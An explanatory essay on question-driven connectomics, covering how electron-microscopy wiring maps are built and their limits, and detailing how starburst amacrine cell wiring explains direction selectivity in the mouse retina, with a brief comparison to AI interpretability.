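# Question-driven connectomics in the retina and the fly compass, and what it suggests for AI interpretability

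## How neural wiring is reconstructed and which questions it can settle

Connectomics maps the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses, or points of contact, between them. The resulting map is called a connectome. The first connectome was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about three hundred neurons, and it took a decade of manual work, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). Researchers have since mapped entire fly brains. Others have used the same methods to trace only a few dozen neurons and test one idea about how a circuit works. Two well-developed cases are the circuit that detects the direction of motion in the mammalian retina and the one that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing.

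### Neurons and synapses

A neuron has a cell body and long, thin branches called neurites. Dendrites are the neurites that collect signals from other cells. The axon is the neurite that carries the neuron's own signal away, and it usually divides many times before it ends. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires, meaning it sends a brief electrical pulse along its axon.

At a synapse, one cell signals to another by releasing a chemical, the neurotransmitter, from a small patch of its membrane. Receptors on the receiving cell bind it. The whole structure spans hundreds of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to *Light microscopy based approach for mapping connectivity with molecular specificity*.

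An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Much of what a circuit computes depends on how the two are arranged. For example, a neuron that gets excitation from one spot in the visual field and inhibition from the spot beside it fires when light falls on the first spot alone but does not fire when light covers both. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter. Glutamate, for instance, excites most neurons in the mammalian brain but inhibits many in the fly brain.

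The starburst amacrine cell, or starburst cell, is a retinal interneuron (a neuron that connects only to nearby cells). Unlike a typical neuron, it has no axon. It receives and sends signals through the same dendrites, and its output synapses are on the outer third of each dendrite.

### Why ordinary light microscopes fail

Neurites can be as thin as a few tens of nanometres and still run for hundreds of micrometres (Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk, *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, 2011). A conventional light microscope cannot separate objects closer than 200 to 300 nanometres side by side, or about 1,000 nanometres in depth (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, 2025). If every neurite in the tissue is stained, neighbours therefore blur together.

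Anatomists labelled a few cells and counted a synapse wherever a swelling on a labelled axon overlapped a labelled dendrite. *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* rejects this classical rule because neurites often lie close together without connecting. *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity* notes that each swelling also borders several possible partners, and the microscope shows only the labelled ones.

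In the retina, Briggman and colleagues inspected 9,260 places where a starburst cell and a ganglion cell (a retinal output neuron) came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. The cells touched at 3,481 places and formed what looked like a synapse at 831, fewer than a quarter of the contacts. Occasionally the cells were only tens of nanometres apart, separated by a thin sheet of glia, the nervous system's support cells, and a light microscope would have shown them as touching. Earlier light-microscope studies of this circuit had contradicted one another.

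Light microscopy has since partly caught up with electron microscopy. Tavakoli and colleagues embed mouse brain tissue in a gel that swells about sixteenfold, giving an effective resolution of roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They checked the tracers' work on 37 stretches of axon whose true course they knew from a separate label, and the tracers took a wrong path in one. The retina and fly reconstructions, though, used electron microscopy.

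### From tissue to a table of connections

*Volume electron microscopy* (Peddie, Genoud and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers usually prepare tissue for imaging. They first fix it with formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde to preserve its structure. They then soak it in salts of heavy metals such as osmium, uranium and lead, so that cell membranes stand out in the electron beam. Finally, they replace the water with a solvent and the solvent with liquid resin, which hardens into a block. Fixatives and stains penetrate only a limited distance, so the sample should generally measure less than a millimetre in at least one dimension. The choice of tissue therefore limits which circuits a study can trace from end to end.

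Microscopists image the block in one of two ways, which Jain and Lichtman call "section then image" and "image then section". In the first, a diamond knife cuts the block into slices, often 50 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope images each slice. In the second, the microscope scans the top face of the block, a knife shaves that face away, and the microscope scans the newly exposed one. The retina study used the second method, removing about 23 nanometres at a time. Thin layers matter because a fine neurite that runs sideways can otherwise be lost between one image and the next. Software then stitches and aligns the images into a single volume.

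The next step is tracing. In its simplest form, a person follows a neurite from image to image and marks points along its centre. The resulting skeleton records where the branch goes but not how thick it is. Newer projects train an artificial neural network to colour in every cell automatically. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (Gillet, Sayre and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of mistake such a network makes, which people have to find and correct. A false split cuts one neuron into pieces, so the neuron loses some of its synapses. A false merge joins two neurons, so one acquires connections that belong to the other.

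The last step is to find the synapses. A person or a second network marks each one by its visible parts, and software assigns its two sides to the neurons they belong to. Counting the synapses from each neuron to each other neuron gives the connection table, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving neuron. Automatic detection is still error-prone. On their best images, from three brain regions of a sweat bee, Gillet and colleagues report scores of 0.52 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false synapses. They discard any pair with fewer than three synapses, reasoning that false detections seldom fall on the same pair repeatedly. The editors of eLife, which published the paper, called the evidence for its tracing method incomplete because it lacks error rates and proofreading times.

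### Targeted reconstruction and exhaustive mapping

Targeted reconstruction traces only the neurons and synapses needed to answer a stated question, while exhaustive mapping reconstructs every neuron and synapse in a volume. A recent example of exhaustive mapping is the map of the male fly's central nervous system that the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

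A reconstruction of a few neurons and a wiring diagram of a whole brain can start from the same images. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million pictures of one female fly's brain. In 2020 Turner-Evans and colleagues traced a small set of heading neurons from these images, and by 2024 a large consortium had used them to produce FlyWire, a wiring diagram of the whole brain. Bock now plans a service for smaller projects that other researchers request, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

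Researchers can also be selective about what they image. Gillet and colleagues imaged the central complex, the insect brain region that represents heading and guides navigation, in six species. They imaged the whole region at a resolution just fine enough to follow the main branches, and only selected parts at the finer resolution needed to see synapses. They estimate that this made imaging 4.5 times faster on average. The saving depends on already knowing that the region repeats the same column of circuitry, because they infer the connections in the other columns from those imaged at the finer resolution.

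Researchers who trace only the cells in their hypothesis will miss any cell they didn't think of. Jain and Lichtman observe that Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who drew many of the first detailed pictures of neurons, showed only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. An exhaustive map avoids that bias, but they concede that its complexity makes any one pathway harder to pick out.

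Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a trained artificial neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, face a similar choice between following one mechanism and cataloguing everything. They can read every connection in their networks but still have to work out what the connections do, so they have reason to look at the few biological circuits in which wiring helped settle how a computation works.

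### Testing a hypothesis against chance

A question-driven study begins with rival hypotheses that predict different wiring. For example, inhibitory cells might contact a target equally from all sides, or most of the synapses might come from the left. The researchers trace the target and the inhibitory cells around it, then count the synapses from each side.

Raw synapse counts can mislead, because neurites that run side by side for a long way have more chances to connect. To correct for this, researchers can compute *r* = *s*/*t* for each group of cell pairs, where *s* is the number of synapses and *t* is the number of places where the neurites touch. If neurons connect wherever they meet, *r* will be about the same for cells on the left and cells on the right. A much higher *r* on the left means that the neurons are selective about their partners. Calculating *t* requires a record of touches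 without synapses, which the retina data include.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies the same logic to the cortex. It compares 706 connected pairs of neurons with control pairs whose axon and dendrite run close together but form no synapse. The connected pairs had more similar visual preferences than the controls, and the number of synapses per unit of axon-dendrite overlap rose with similarity. Neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences, so without the controls, the cells' positions alone could have explained the result.

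This control can miss a highly specific circuit, because an axon may grow only into places where the right partners are, which leaves *r* flat. The plain synapse count is the better guide to what signals a neuron receives. The ratio is relevant to how the wiring came about and whether a pattern in the counts is more than an accident of geometry.

### What the images leave out

Tracing refutes a hypothesis more firmly than it confirms one. If a mechanism needs a synapse between two kinds of cell, and those cells touch hundreds of times without forming one, the mechanism is probably wrong. Finding the synapse doesn't confirm the mechanism, because electron microscope images usually don't show several of the things that determine what a synapse does.

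A synapse's sign is whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In larger animals, experts can often tell the sign from the symmetry of the synapse or the shape of its vesicles (the packets that hold transmitter), but in the fly they cannot do so reliably. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network on fly neurons whose transmitter was already known. The network identified the right transmitter for 87% of individual synapses and, by majority vote across each neuron's synapses, for 94% of neurons. It got only about a third of the known serotonin cell types right. Even when the predicted transmitter is correct, the receptor is still unknown, and *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that the sign depends on both.

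A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers use the number of synapses, and sometimes the area of contact, as a stand-in for strength. But synapses that look alike can differ in their effect, as *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience* stresses, so ten synapses need not have twice the influence of five.

Neurons also communicate outside chemical synapses. Gap junctions are channels that let electrical current pass directly from cell to cell. The imaging behind *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* was too coarse to detect them. A worm study, *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, marked them throughout, but it warns that uneven staining and slanted membranes make them easy to misjudge. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and small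 proteins called neuropeptides, can change how a whole circuit responds without visibly changing its wiring. Neuropeptides are common in the central complex, so leaving them out directly limits what a wiring diagram can explain about the fly's sense of heading.

Finally, the tissue is dead, so the images show one animal at one moment. Synapses change with learning, age and even the time of day, as Sprecher (2024) points out in *Disentangling how the brain is wired*. The images also record no neural activity. A retinal ganglion cell's shape does not reveal its preferred direction of motion, so Briggman and colleagues had to record the living cells' responses before they fixed the same piece of retina. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* treats the pathways it finds as putative until experiments on function or behaviour confirm them. The worm's wiring diagram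 is some forty years old, yet Jain and Lichtman judge that a grand synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour is still elusive.

### The retina's question and the fly's

In the retina, the sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, photoreceptors respond to light, bipolar cells carry excitatory signals from them to the inner retina, and ganglion cells send the result to the brain. A direction-selective ganglion cell fires for motion in its preferred direction and fires little for motion in the opposite, null direction. No single photoreceptor can signal direction, because a passing spot of light affects it the same way whichever direction the spot is travelling, so the circuit has to compare different places at different times. The ganglion cell might receive extra inhibition during null motion, extra excitation during preferred motion, or both. The imbalance might come from asymmetrical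 wiring, or from symmetrical wiring whose synapses differ in strength. Tracing can detect asymmetrical wiring directly, but differences in strength alone would leave the map looking symmetrical.

A fly's heading poses a different problem, because the fly has to remember it. Compass neurons in the central complex track which way the fly is facing, even when it has no landmarks. Theorists proposed that these neurons belong to a ring attractor, a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back on each other) that can hold a single patch of activity at any position on a circle without outside input. Such a network needs connections that sustain activity near the patch and suppress it elsewhere, and others that shift the patch when the fly turns. For years, modelers guessed at these connections, largely from where neurites overlapped under light microscopes. *A connectome of the Drosophila central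 complex reveals network motifs* calls connectivity a key untested assumption in most of these models.

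## How starburst cells give ganglion cells a preferred direction

For *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, Barlow and Levick (1965) recorded spikes (a neuron's electrical pulses) from single ganglion cells while moving spots and edges across a rabbit's field of view. They concluded that inhibition cancels the response to motion in the null direction. In 2011, connectomics researchers became the first to trace enough of the wiring to check how the retina could deliver that inhibition.

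### The veto

Barlow and Levick first ruled out simpler explanations. The eye's optics could not explain the selectivity, because two cells responding to the same part of the image could prefer opposite directions. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the scene in which light makes it fire, and cells did not respond faster at one end of this field than at the other. The selectivity also worked over small distances. In ten cells, they moved an edge behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the two directions gave the same response. This happened at slit widths between 0.1 and 0.4 degrees of visual angle, while a whole receptive field was several degrees across. Each ganglion cell therefore had to contain many small direction detectors.

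They considered two designs for such a detector. An object moving in the preferred direction crosses three neighbouring points, A, B and C, in that order. In the conjunction design, the signal from A is delayed so that it arrives at the same time as the signal from B, and the detector responds only when the two coincide. In the veto design, each point sends inhibition to its neighbour in the null direction. When an object moves in that direction, from C to B to A, inhibition from C cancels the response at B, and inhibition from B cancels the response at A. When it moves the other way, A's signal gets through before B's inhibition arrives. The inhibition doesn't need a special delay, as long as it lasts longer than the excitation.

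To choose between the designs, Barlow and Levick lit two narrow slits, first separately and then one after the other. With the slits about 0.3 degrees apart, one cell fired an average of 5.1 spikes to the first slit alone and 3.2 to the second, or 8.3 in total. It fired only 1.6 spikes when they lit the slits in the null order, so something was suppressing the response. In the preferred order it fired 13.9, more than the total, which looks like the conjunction design. They judged this boost less important than the suppression. The two effects were nearly the same size at this distance, but only the suppression remained when the slits were twice as far apart.

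Other observations also suggested a veto. A spot that moved steadily in the null direction evoked no spikes, but if it paused partway, the cell fired when it moved again, as if the inhibition had worn off. The cells also fired for small movements in either direction at the edge of the receptive field that preferred motion crosses first. The veto design can explain this too, because the inhibition that would normally suppress responses at that edge comes from points further in, which a spot that stays at the edge never crosses.

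Barlow and Levick tentatively attributed the veto to horizontal cells, interneurons close to the photoreceptors, which they thought acted on bipolar cells. Later work pointed to starburst cells, which inhibit the ganglion cell directly. Destroying the starburst cells or using drugs to block their inhibitory transmitter, GABA, abolishes direction selectivity.

### What the recordings left open

The most direct evidence about this connection came from paired recordings, in which researchers stimulate one starburst cell and measure the current it causes in a ganglion cell. *An Asymmetric Increase in Inhibitory Synapse Number Underlies the Development* (Morrie and Feller, 2015) reports that a starburst cell on the ganglion cell's null side, the side from which null motion approaches, causes about three times as much inhibition as one on the preferred side. If a ganglion cell prefers rightward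 motion, null motion comes from the right, and a starburst cell on the right reaches the ganglion cell with dendrites that point left. Starburst dendrites respond best to motion away from their own cell body, so leftward motion makes these dendrites release GABA just when the ganglion cell should stay silent.

The recordings could not show whether null-side cells formed more synapses or stronger ones.

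It was also unclear how a ganglion cell gets the right inputs. Synapses might form according to where the starburst cell's body lies, or according to which way each of its dendrites points. These rules usually predict the same synapses, because a starburst cell on the null side reaches the ganglion cell mainly with dendrites that point in the null direction. The predictions differ for starburst cells above or below the ganglion cell in the example, because their dendrites spread over it at various angles, some leaning towards the null direction and some away from it.

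Starburst cells release both GABA and acetylcholine, which excites ganglion cells. The role of acetylcholine was also uncertain. Some theorists proposed a push-pull mechanism, in which starburst cells inhibit the ganglion cell during null motion and excite it during preferred motion. This would require synapses from starburst dendrites that point in the preferred direction, because preferred motion activates those dendrites.

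### Tracing the circuit

Briggman and colleagues first filled the ganglion cells of a living mouse retina with a dye that brightens when calcium enters an active cell. They then projected bars moving in eight directions onto the photoreceptors. Of the 634 cell bodies they imaged, 25 belonged to On–Off direction-selective ganglion cells, which respond both when light appears and when it goes away. The preferred directions of these 25 cells fell into four groups, 90 degrees apart.

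They then fixed the same retina and imaged a 350 by 300 by 60 micrometre block of it under the electron microscope. They used blood vessels visible in both sets of images to find the recorded cells again. They traced the dendrites of six direction-selective cells, at least one from each group.

The output synapses of a starburst cell sit on swellings that wrap around the receiving dendrite, so the team picked 24 contacts of this shape on the six ganglion cells and followed each incoming neurite back to its cell body. All 24 belonged to starburst cells. The team then traced most of the dendrites of these 24 cells, about 11% of the starburst cells in the block, and inspected the 9,260 places where one of these dendrites came close to a traced ganglion cell. They counted a contact as a putative synapse if a starburst swelling touched the ganglion cell, which gave the total of 831. At another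 2,650 places, only a thin stretch of starburst dendrite touched the ganglion cell, and they called these contacts incidental.

They had to identify the synapses by shape because their stain darkened the surfaces of the cells and left the insides clear. This makes thin neurites easier to follow but hides the vesicles that normally mark a synapse. As a check, they stained a second retina conventionally and examined 43 wraparound contacts. All 43 had the internal structure of a synapse, and none of the incidental contacts they saw there did. Even with no errors in 43 contacts, the true error rate could still be up to about 7%, which would be 58 of the 831. Errors on that scale could not have produced the main result, but they could matter for the small number of synapses that break the pattern.

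### Null-side synapses and null-pointing dendrites

Most of the synapses came from starburst cells on the null side. Briggman and colleagues sorted the synapses by the direction of the line from the starburst cell body to the ganglion cell body. This line lay within 45 degrees of the null direction for 524 synapses and within 45 degrees of the preferred direction for 41. The remaining 266 came from starburst cells off to either side.

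They also measured the direction of each dendrite from the starburst cell body to the synapse. On average, it differed from the ganglion cell's preferred direction by 165.2 degrees, where 180 would be exactly opposite. The standard deviation was 51.7 degrees, so the rule is a strong tendency with many exceptions. Dendrites that ran between two of the four main directions sometimes connected to ganglion cells with different preferred directions.

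The starburst cells off to the side made it possible to tell the two rules apart. If only the position of the cell body mattered, dendrites leaning towards the null direction and dendrites leaning away from it would form synapses equally often. But 200 of the 266 synapses from these cells (75.2%) were on dendrites that ran closer to the null direction than the line between the cell bodies did. The average difference was 24.3 degrees. If each synapse were an independent coin toss, the expected count would be 133, with a standard deviation of about 8, so 200 would be extremely unlikely. Synapses on the same cell aren't independent, so 200 is less unlikely than this calculation suggests, but the effect is large.

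Different branches of one starburst cell can therefore connect to ganglion cells with different preferred directions. In one starburst cell that overlapped all six ganglion cells, the branches running north formed synapses mostly with the ganglion cell that preferred southward motion. They avoided the cells that preferred eastward and westward motion, although they also ran through those cells' dendrites.

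### Could chance contacts explain it?

Starburst and ganglion cell dendrites run together in tight bundles, so null-pointing dendrites might have more synapses only because they touch the ganglion cells more often. This is a serious concern because the team found the starburst cells by tracing back from synapses, which could have biased the sample toward cells that overlapped the ganglion cells on the null side.

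The incidental contacts provide the control. Briggman and colleagues plotted all 3,481 touches, 24% of which are synapses, in the same way as the synapses alone and found no bias towards the null direction. They did not publish a count of touches for each side, but assuming that the touches are spread evenly around the circle gives a rough estimate. A quarter would fall within 45 degrees of the null direction, a quarter within 45 degrees of the preferred direction and half in between. Dividing the number of synapses in each group by the number of touches gives the group's ratio *r*.

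| Position of starburst cell | Touches, if spread evenly | Synapses expected by chance | Synapses found | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null side | 870 | 208 | 524 | 0.60 |
| Off to either side | 1,740 | 415 | 266 | 0.15 |
| Preferred side | 870 | 208 | 41 | 0.05 |

On this estimate, a touch from a null-side cell is about thirteen times as likely to be a synapse as a touch from a preferred-side cell. The exact figures depend on assuming an even spread. But chance could explain the result only if null-side cells touched the ganglion cells thirteen times as often as preferred-side cells did, which would have been obvious in the plot.

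### What the wiring ruled out

The tracing is strong evidence against any model in which starburst cells connect equally from all sides and differ only in the strength of their synapses. It also rules out wiring based only on the position of the cell body. Branches of the same cell connect to different partners, so synapse formation must depend on the dendrite's geometry or activity, not only on which two cells meet.

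The simple push-pull model also lost most of its support, because it needs synapses from dendrites that point in the preferred direction and the team found very few. They did not rule out a different version, in which starburst cells inhibit bipolar cell terminals during motion in the null direction and so reduce the excitation before it reaches the ganglion cell.

The map also fits some of Barlow and Levick's observations that it was not designed to explain. The starburst synapses cover the ganglion cell's whole dendritic tree, as expected if small movements anywhere in the receptive field can trigger the veto. Because the inhibition comes from one side, it leaves an edge of the receptive field uncovered, which would explain why the ganglion cell responds to motion in both directions there.

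The team relied on earlier recordings and drug experiments to identify the synapses as inhibitory, because the images alone did not show this. Those experiments had shown that GABA carries the veto.

Acetylcholine was harder to explain. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* notes that about 90% of the wraparound synapses come from null-side cells, yet stimulating a starburst cell on any side of a ganglion cell excites it through acetylcholine. Briggman and colleagues suggested that a few of the synapses might be specialised for acetylcholine and arranged evenly around the ganglion cell. In that case the 41 preferred-side synapses matter a great deal, and a small error in identification would affect them most. Alternatively, acetylcholine might spread through the fluid between cells and act on receptors away from any synapse, in which case a map of synapses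 would miss the connection altogether.

### How the asymmetry develops

Morrie and Feller investigated synapse number in a different way, by recording from mice in the second week after birth, when the asymmetry appears. They replaced the calcium in the fluid around the retina with strontium, which makes a stimulated starburst cell release its packets of GABA one at a time over a longer period. Each packet causes a small, separate current in the ganglion cell. The size of these currents reflects the strength of the synapses, and their frequency reflects the number of synapses and how readily each releases a packet.

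Seven to eight days after birth, null-side and preferred-side starburst cells produced currents of similar size and frequency. By days 13 and 14, the frequency was about three times higher on the null side, while the size had not changed significantly. Morrie and Feller stimulated the starburst cells twice in quick succession to test whether the null-side synapses had just become more likely to release GABA. The second response is weaker than the first by an amount that depends on the probability of release, and this drop was the same on both sides. Null-side cells had therefore formed more synapses. The experiment can't exclude a small difference in strength, because it included eight pairs of cells on each side at the later age and the currents tended to be slightly larger on the null side.

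Their recordings also support the dendrite rule. The null-pointing dendrites of a starburst cell on the preferred side can reach only the far tips of the ganglion cell's dendrites. Currents that start so far from the cell body should rise more slowly by the time they reach it, and they did. The only preferred-side starburst cell with frequent currents was also the only one within 50 micrometres of its ganglion cell, close enough for its null-pointing dendrites to overlap the ganglion cell extensively.

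The ratio between the null and preferred sides was three to one in the recordings and thirteen to one in the traced tissue. The ratios may differ because the mouse whose retina Briggman and colleagues traced was 29 days old, about twice the age of Morrie and Feller's oldest animals, and because the tracing pooled cells at many distances while the recordings compared chosen pairs. Both studies found more synapses from the null side, but neither reliably measures how much more inhibition a ganglion cell receives from that side in normal vision.

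It is less clear what guides the growth of these synapses. According to *Direction-Selective Circuitry in Rat Retina Develops Independently*, the circuit forms without GABA, acetylcholine or spikes. But *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* reports that disrupting the retina's early spontaneous activity in mice changes the wiring. Ganglion cells tuned to horizontal motion form fewer connections with null-pointing starburst dendrites, and their inhibition no longer lines up with the null direction. Ganglion cells tuned to vertical motion keep their asymmetrical inhibition. The results may conflict because the experiments used different species or removed different kinds of activity. If the two axes do develop differently, one rule will not explain the wiring of both.

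### A ganglion cell outside the starburst layers

The dendrites of starburst cells and On–Off ganglion cells lie in the same thin layers of the retina, which gave anatomists a good reason to look for connections between the two. J-type ganglion cells are also direction-selective, but most of their dendrites lie in a different layer, so researchers thought these cells' selectivity probably came from another source.

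Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric connections with starburst amacrine cells underlie the upward motion selectivity*, found that J-type cells depend on starburst cells after all. They scored each cell's selectivity from 0 (equal responses to both directions) to 1 (a response to only one). Blocking all inhibition lowered the average score from 0.59 to 0.04. A drug that silences the output of starburst cells also abolished the selectivity. They then made starburst cells sensitive to blue light and flashed small spots of it around each J-type cell. Only flashes on one side of the cell body substantially inhibited the J-type cell. The inhibition peaked about 5 milliseconds after the current in the starburst cells, which suggests a direct connection.

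Wang and Zhang think the synapses lie in a narrow zone near the J-type cell's body, where its dendrites pass through a starburst layer on the way to their own layer. They acknowledge that no one has yet observed these synapses directly. Tracing a handful of J-type cells through this zone with electron microscopy could reveal them. A study that looked for starburst partners only among cells whose dendrites branch mainly in a starburst layer would leave out J-type cells.

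The excitation of J-type cells is also asymmetric. Signals arrive quickly from the outer parts of the dendrites and slowly from the parts near the cell body. Motion in the preferred direction reaches the slow inputs first and the fast ones later, so their effects coincide. Wang and Zhang attribute the difference in speed to different kinds of bipolar cell connecting to different parts of the dendrites. In a simulation, making the excitation equal in both directions reduced the selectivity only slightly, much less than making the inhibition equal did.

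### Ganglion cells without directional starburst input

The wiring supports a simple account of direction selectivity, in which each quadrant of a starburst cell responds to motion in one direction and inhibits the ganglion cells that prefer the opposite direction. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (Calbiague-Garcia, Varro and colleagues, 2025), a review of amacrine cells, describes the same mechanism. If this account is right, the ganglion cell gets its selectivity from the starburst dendrites, so it should lose that selectivity if the dendrites respond equally to all directions.

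Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*. They used mice whose starburst cells could not inhibit one another, blocked the signals from photoreceptors and bipolar cells with drugs, and drove the starburst cells directly with light. They measured the inhibitory currents in ganglion cells to see what the starburst cells were sending. Their own selectivity index, which also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.33 for these currents in normal mice and 0.28 in mice that lacked only the mutual inhibition. When the photoreceptor and bipolar cell signals were blocked as well, the index fell to 0.07, so the inhibition was almost the same for every direction of motion.

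All seven ganglion cells that the team recorded still fired selectively, even though they should have received strong inhibition whichever way the stimulus moved. They kept their preferred directions and were tuned about as sharply, but they fired for a shorter time.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by the timing of GABA and acetylcholine. A ganglion cell receives acetylcholine from starburst cells on all sides but GABA mainly from the null side. When something moves in the preferred direction, it reaches the preferred-side starburst cells first, and their acetylcholine excites the ganglion cell before the GABA arrives. When it moves in the null direction, the two arrive together and the GABA cancels the excitation. In normal retinas, blocking the receptors for acetylcholine delayed excitation by about 26 milliseconds, enough to remove most of its lead over inhibition during preferred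 motion. The team also simulated a ganglion cell that received twice as much inhibition as excitation in every direction, and differences in timing alone made it direction-selective at all but the slowest speed.

This mechanism is close to the original veto, in which excitation gets through if it arrives before the inhibition. It also depends on the wiring that Briggman and colleagues found, because there would be no difference in timing if GABA came equally from all sides. The results are therefore consistent with the map, but the usual explanation of how the map produces direction selectivity was incomplete, because the same asymmetrical synapses support two mechanisms, one based on the amount of inhibition and the other on its timing. Hanson and colleagues suggest that timing matters more at the start of the response and the amount of inhibition matters more later.

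If either mechanism can work without the other, removing one and seeing little change does not show that it was unimportant. Researchers had relied on that inference for decades when they blocked acetylcholine, found that ganglion cells remained selective, and concluded that acetylcholine only boosted their responses. Similarly, Hanson and colleagues' result shows that ganglion cells can be selective without directional starburst output, but not that they normally work that way.

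The experiment was also highly artificial, because it silenced the bipolar cells, which normally provide much of the excitation, and activated starburst cells in a way that never happens in normal vision. Earlier studies in rabbits had found no such head start from acetylcholine, and Hanson and colleagues could only suggest reasons for the difference.

Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, injected current into 37 mouse ganglion cells to imitate the excitation and inhibition that motion causes, varying the timing and strength of these inputs independently. The cells scored 0.55 on a selectivity index from 0 to 1 when both timing and strength varied with direction, and 0.35 when only timing did. Timing alone can therefore produce moderate selectivity, but sharp tuning also needed differences in strength.

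That result doesn't directly measure how much timing contributes in a living retina. Huang and colleagues based their currents on recordings from rabbits and injected them mostly into other types of ganglion cell. They also shifted the inhibition by half a second between the preferred and null directions, whereas Hanson and colleagues measured offsets equivalent to about 30 micrometres on the retina, or roughly 30 milliseconds at a similar speed.

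Huang and colleagues also found that selectivity weakened when they made the excitation equal in all directions. Researchers still disagree about whether the excitation from bipolar cells varies with direction. Some imaged the release of glutamate, the bipolar cells' transmitter, and found no difference between directions, while more recent studies found that certain bipolar cells favour one. The 2011 reconstruction can't settle this, because Briggman and colleagues traced only the starburst and ganglion cells.

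## Why a starburst dendrite responds to outward motion

A starburst dendrite responds most strongly to outward motion, from the cell body towards the tip. Its synapses onto ganglion cells use this preference but do not explain it. Bipolar cells excite the dendrite, and when researchers began to trace this circuit, the evidence suggested that bipolar cells do not favour any direction. The preference therefore had to come from the dendrite itself or from the arrangement of its inputs.

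One explanation needs no special wiring. Electrical signals take time to travel along a thin dendrite, and a starburst cell's output synapses are on the outer third, so excitation that enters near the cell body takes longer to reach them than excitation that enters further out. Outward motion activates the near inputs first, so the near and far signals arrive together and add up. Inward motion activates the far inputs first, so the signals arrive one after the other.

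Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* that this explanation conflicts with recordings from the cell body. The delays are reversed there, so an electrode should record a stronger response to inward motion, but it records a stronger response to outward motion. Kim and colleagues allowed that voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrite might resolve the conflict, but they proposed that the main delay arises earlier, in the bipolar cells.

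### Slow inputs near the cell body, fast ones further out

Mice have more than a dozen types of bipolar cell. Off types respond when light dims, and On types when it brightens. Within each group, sustained types keep releasing glutamate for as long as the stimulus lasts, while transient types release a burst at the start and little afterwards. Some types also start later than others. Kim and colleagues predicted that slow, sustained types contact a starburst dendrite near the cell body and fast, transient types further out, an idea known as space-time wiring.

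To test it, Kim and colleagues used the block of mouse retina that Briggman and colleagues had imaged. Laboratory staff and volunteers playing an online game called EyeWire reconstructed 79 Off starburst cells, and the staff traced the axons of 195 Off bipolar cells. The stain in this block hides vesicles, and nobody could reliably recognise a bipolar cell's synapses by their outer shape, so Kim and colleagues used the contact area between two cells as a stand-in for synapses.

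They sorted the bipolar axons into five types by depth and size. Two types, BC2 and BC3a, touched the starburst cells more than the others. BC2 mostly touched dendrites near the cell body, while BC3a mostly touched them further out, although its contact dropped sharply close to the tips. Other groups had already imaged calcium and glutamate at bipolar axons, and in their data BC2's response lagged BC3a's by 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is the order the hypothesis requires.

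Each bipolar type lies at a particular depth in the retina, so BC2 and BC3a might touch starburst dendrites more often only because they lie at the same depth as the dendrites. Kim and colleagues calculated how much contact shared depth would produce by itself. Starburst dendrites slope slightly towards BC3a's layer as they run outward, but the slope was too small to explain how quickly contact with BC2 fell. BC3a, BC3b and BC4 lie at the same depth, yet BC3a made far more contact than the other two. If depth alone determined contact, the outer dendrite would receive strong BC4 input. BC4 responds later than BC2, so that input would favour inward motion.

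### From a time lag to a preferred direction

Kim and colleagues described the circuit with a model in which position varies only along the dendrite:

*O*(*t*) = [∫∫ *W*(*x*, *t* − *t*′) *I*(*x*, *t*′) d*x* d*t*′]₊

*W*(*x*, *t*) = *U*ₛ(*x*) *v*ₛ(*t*) + *U*ₜ(*x*) *v*ₜ(*t*)

*I*(*x*, *t*′) is the visual stimulus at position *x* and time *t*′, and *O*(*t*) is the dendrite's output at time *t*. The filter *W* gives the effect of a stimulus at position *x* after a delay of *t* − *t*′. The integral adds these effects over all positions and all earlier times. The brackets with the plus sign set any negative total to zero.

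The second line divides the filter between the sustained BC2 cells (subscript s) and the transient BC3a cells (subscript t). *U*ₛ and *U*ₜ give the amount of input from each type at each position. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the contact areas. *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ describe how each type's response changes over time. *v*ₛ is a single positive hump, while *v*ₜ rises earlier and then dips below zero. The dip represents a bipolar cell releasing less glutamate than at rest, which reduces excitation rather than adding inhibition.

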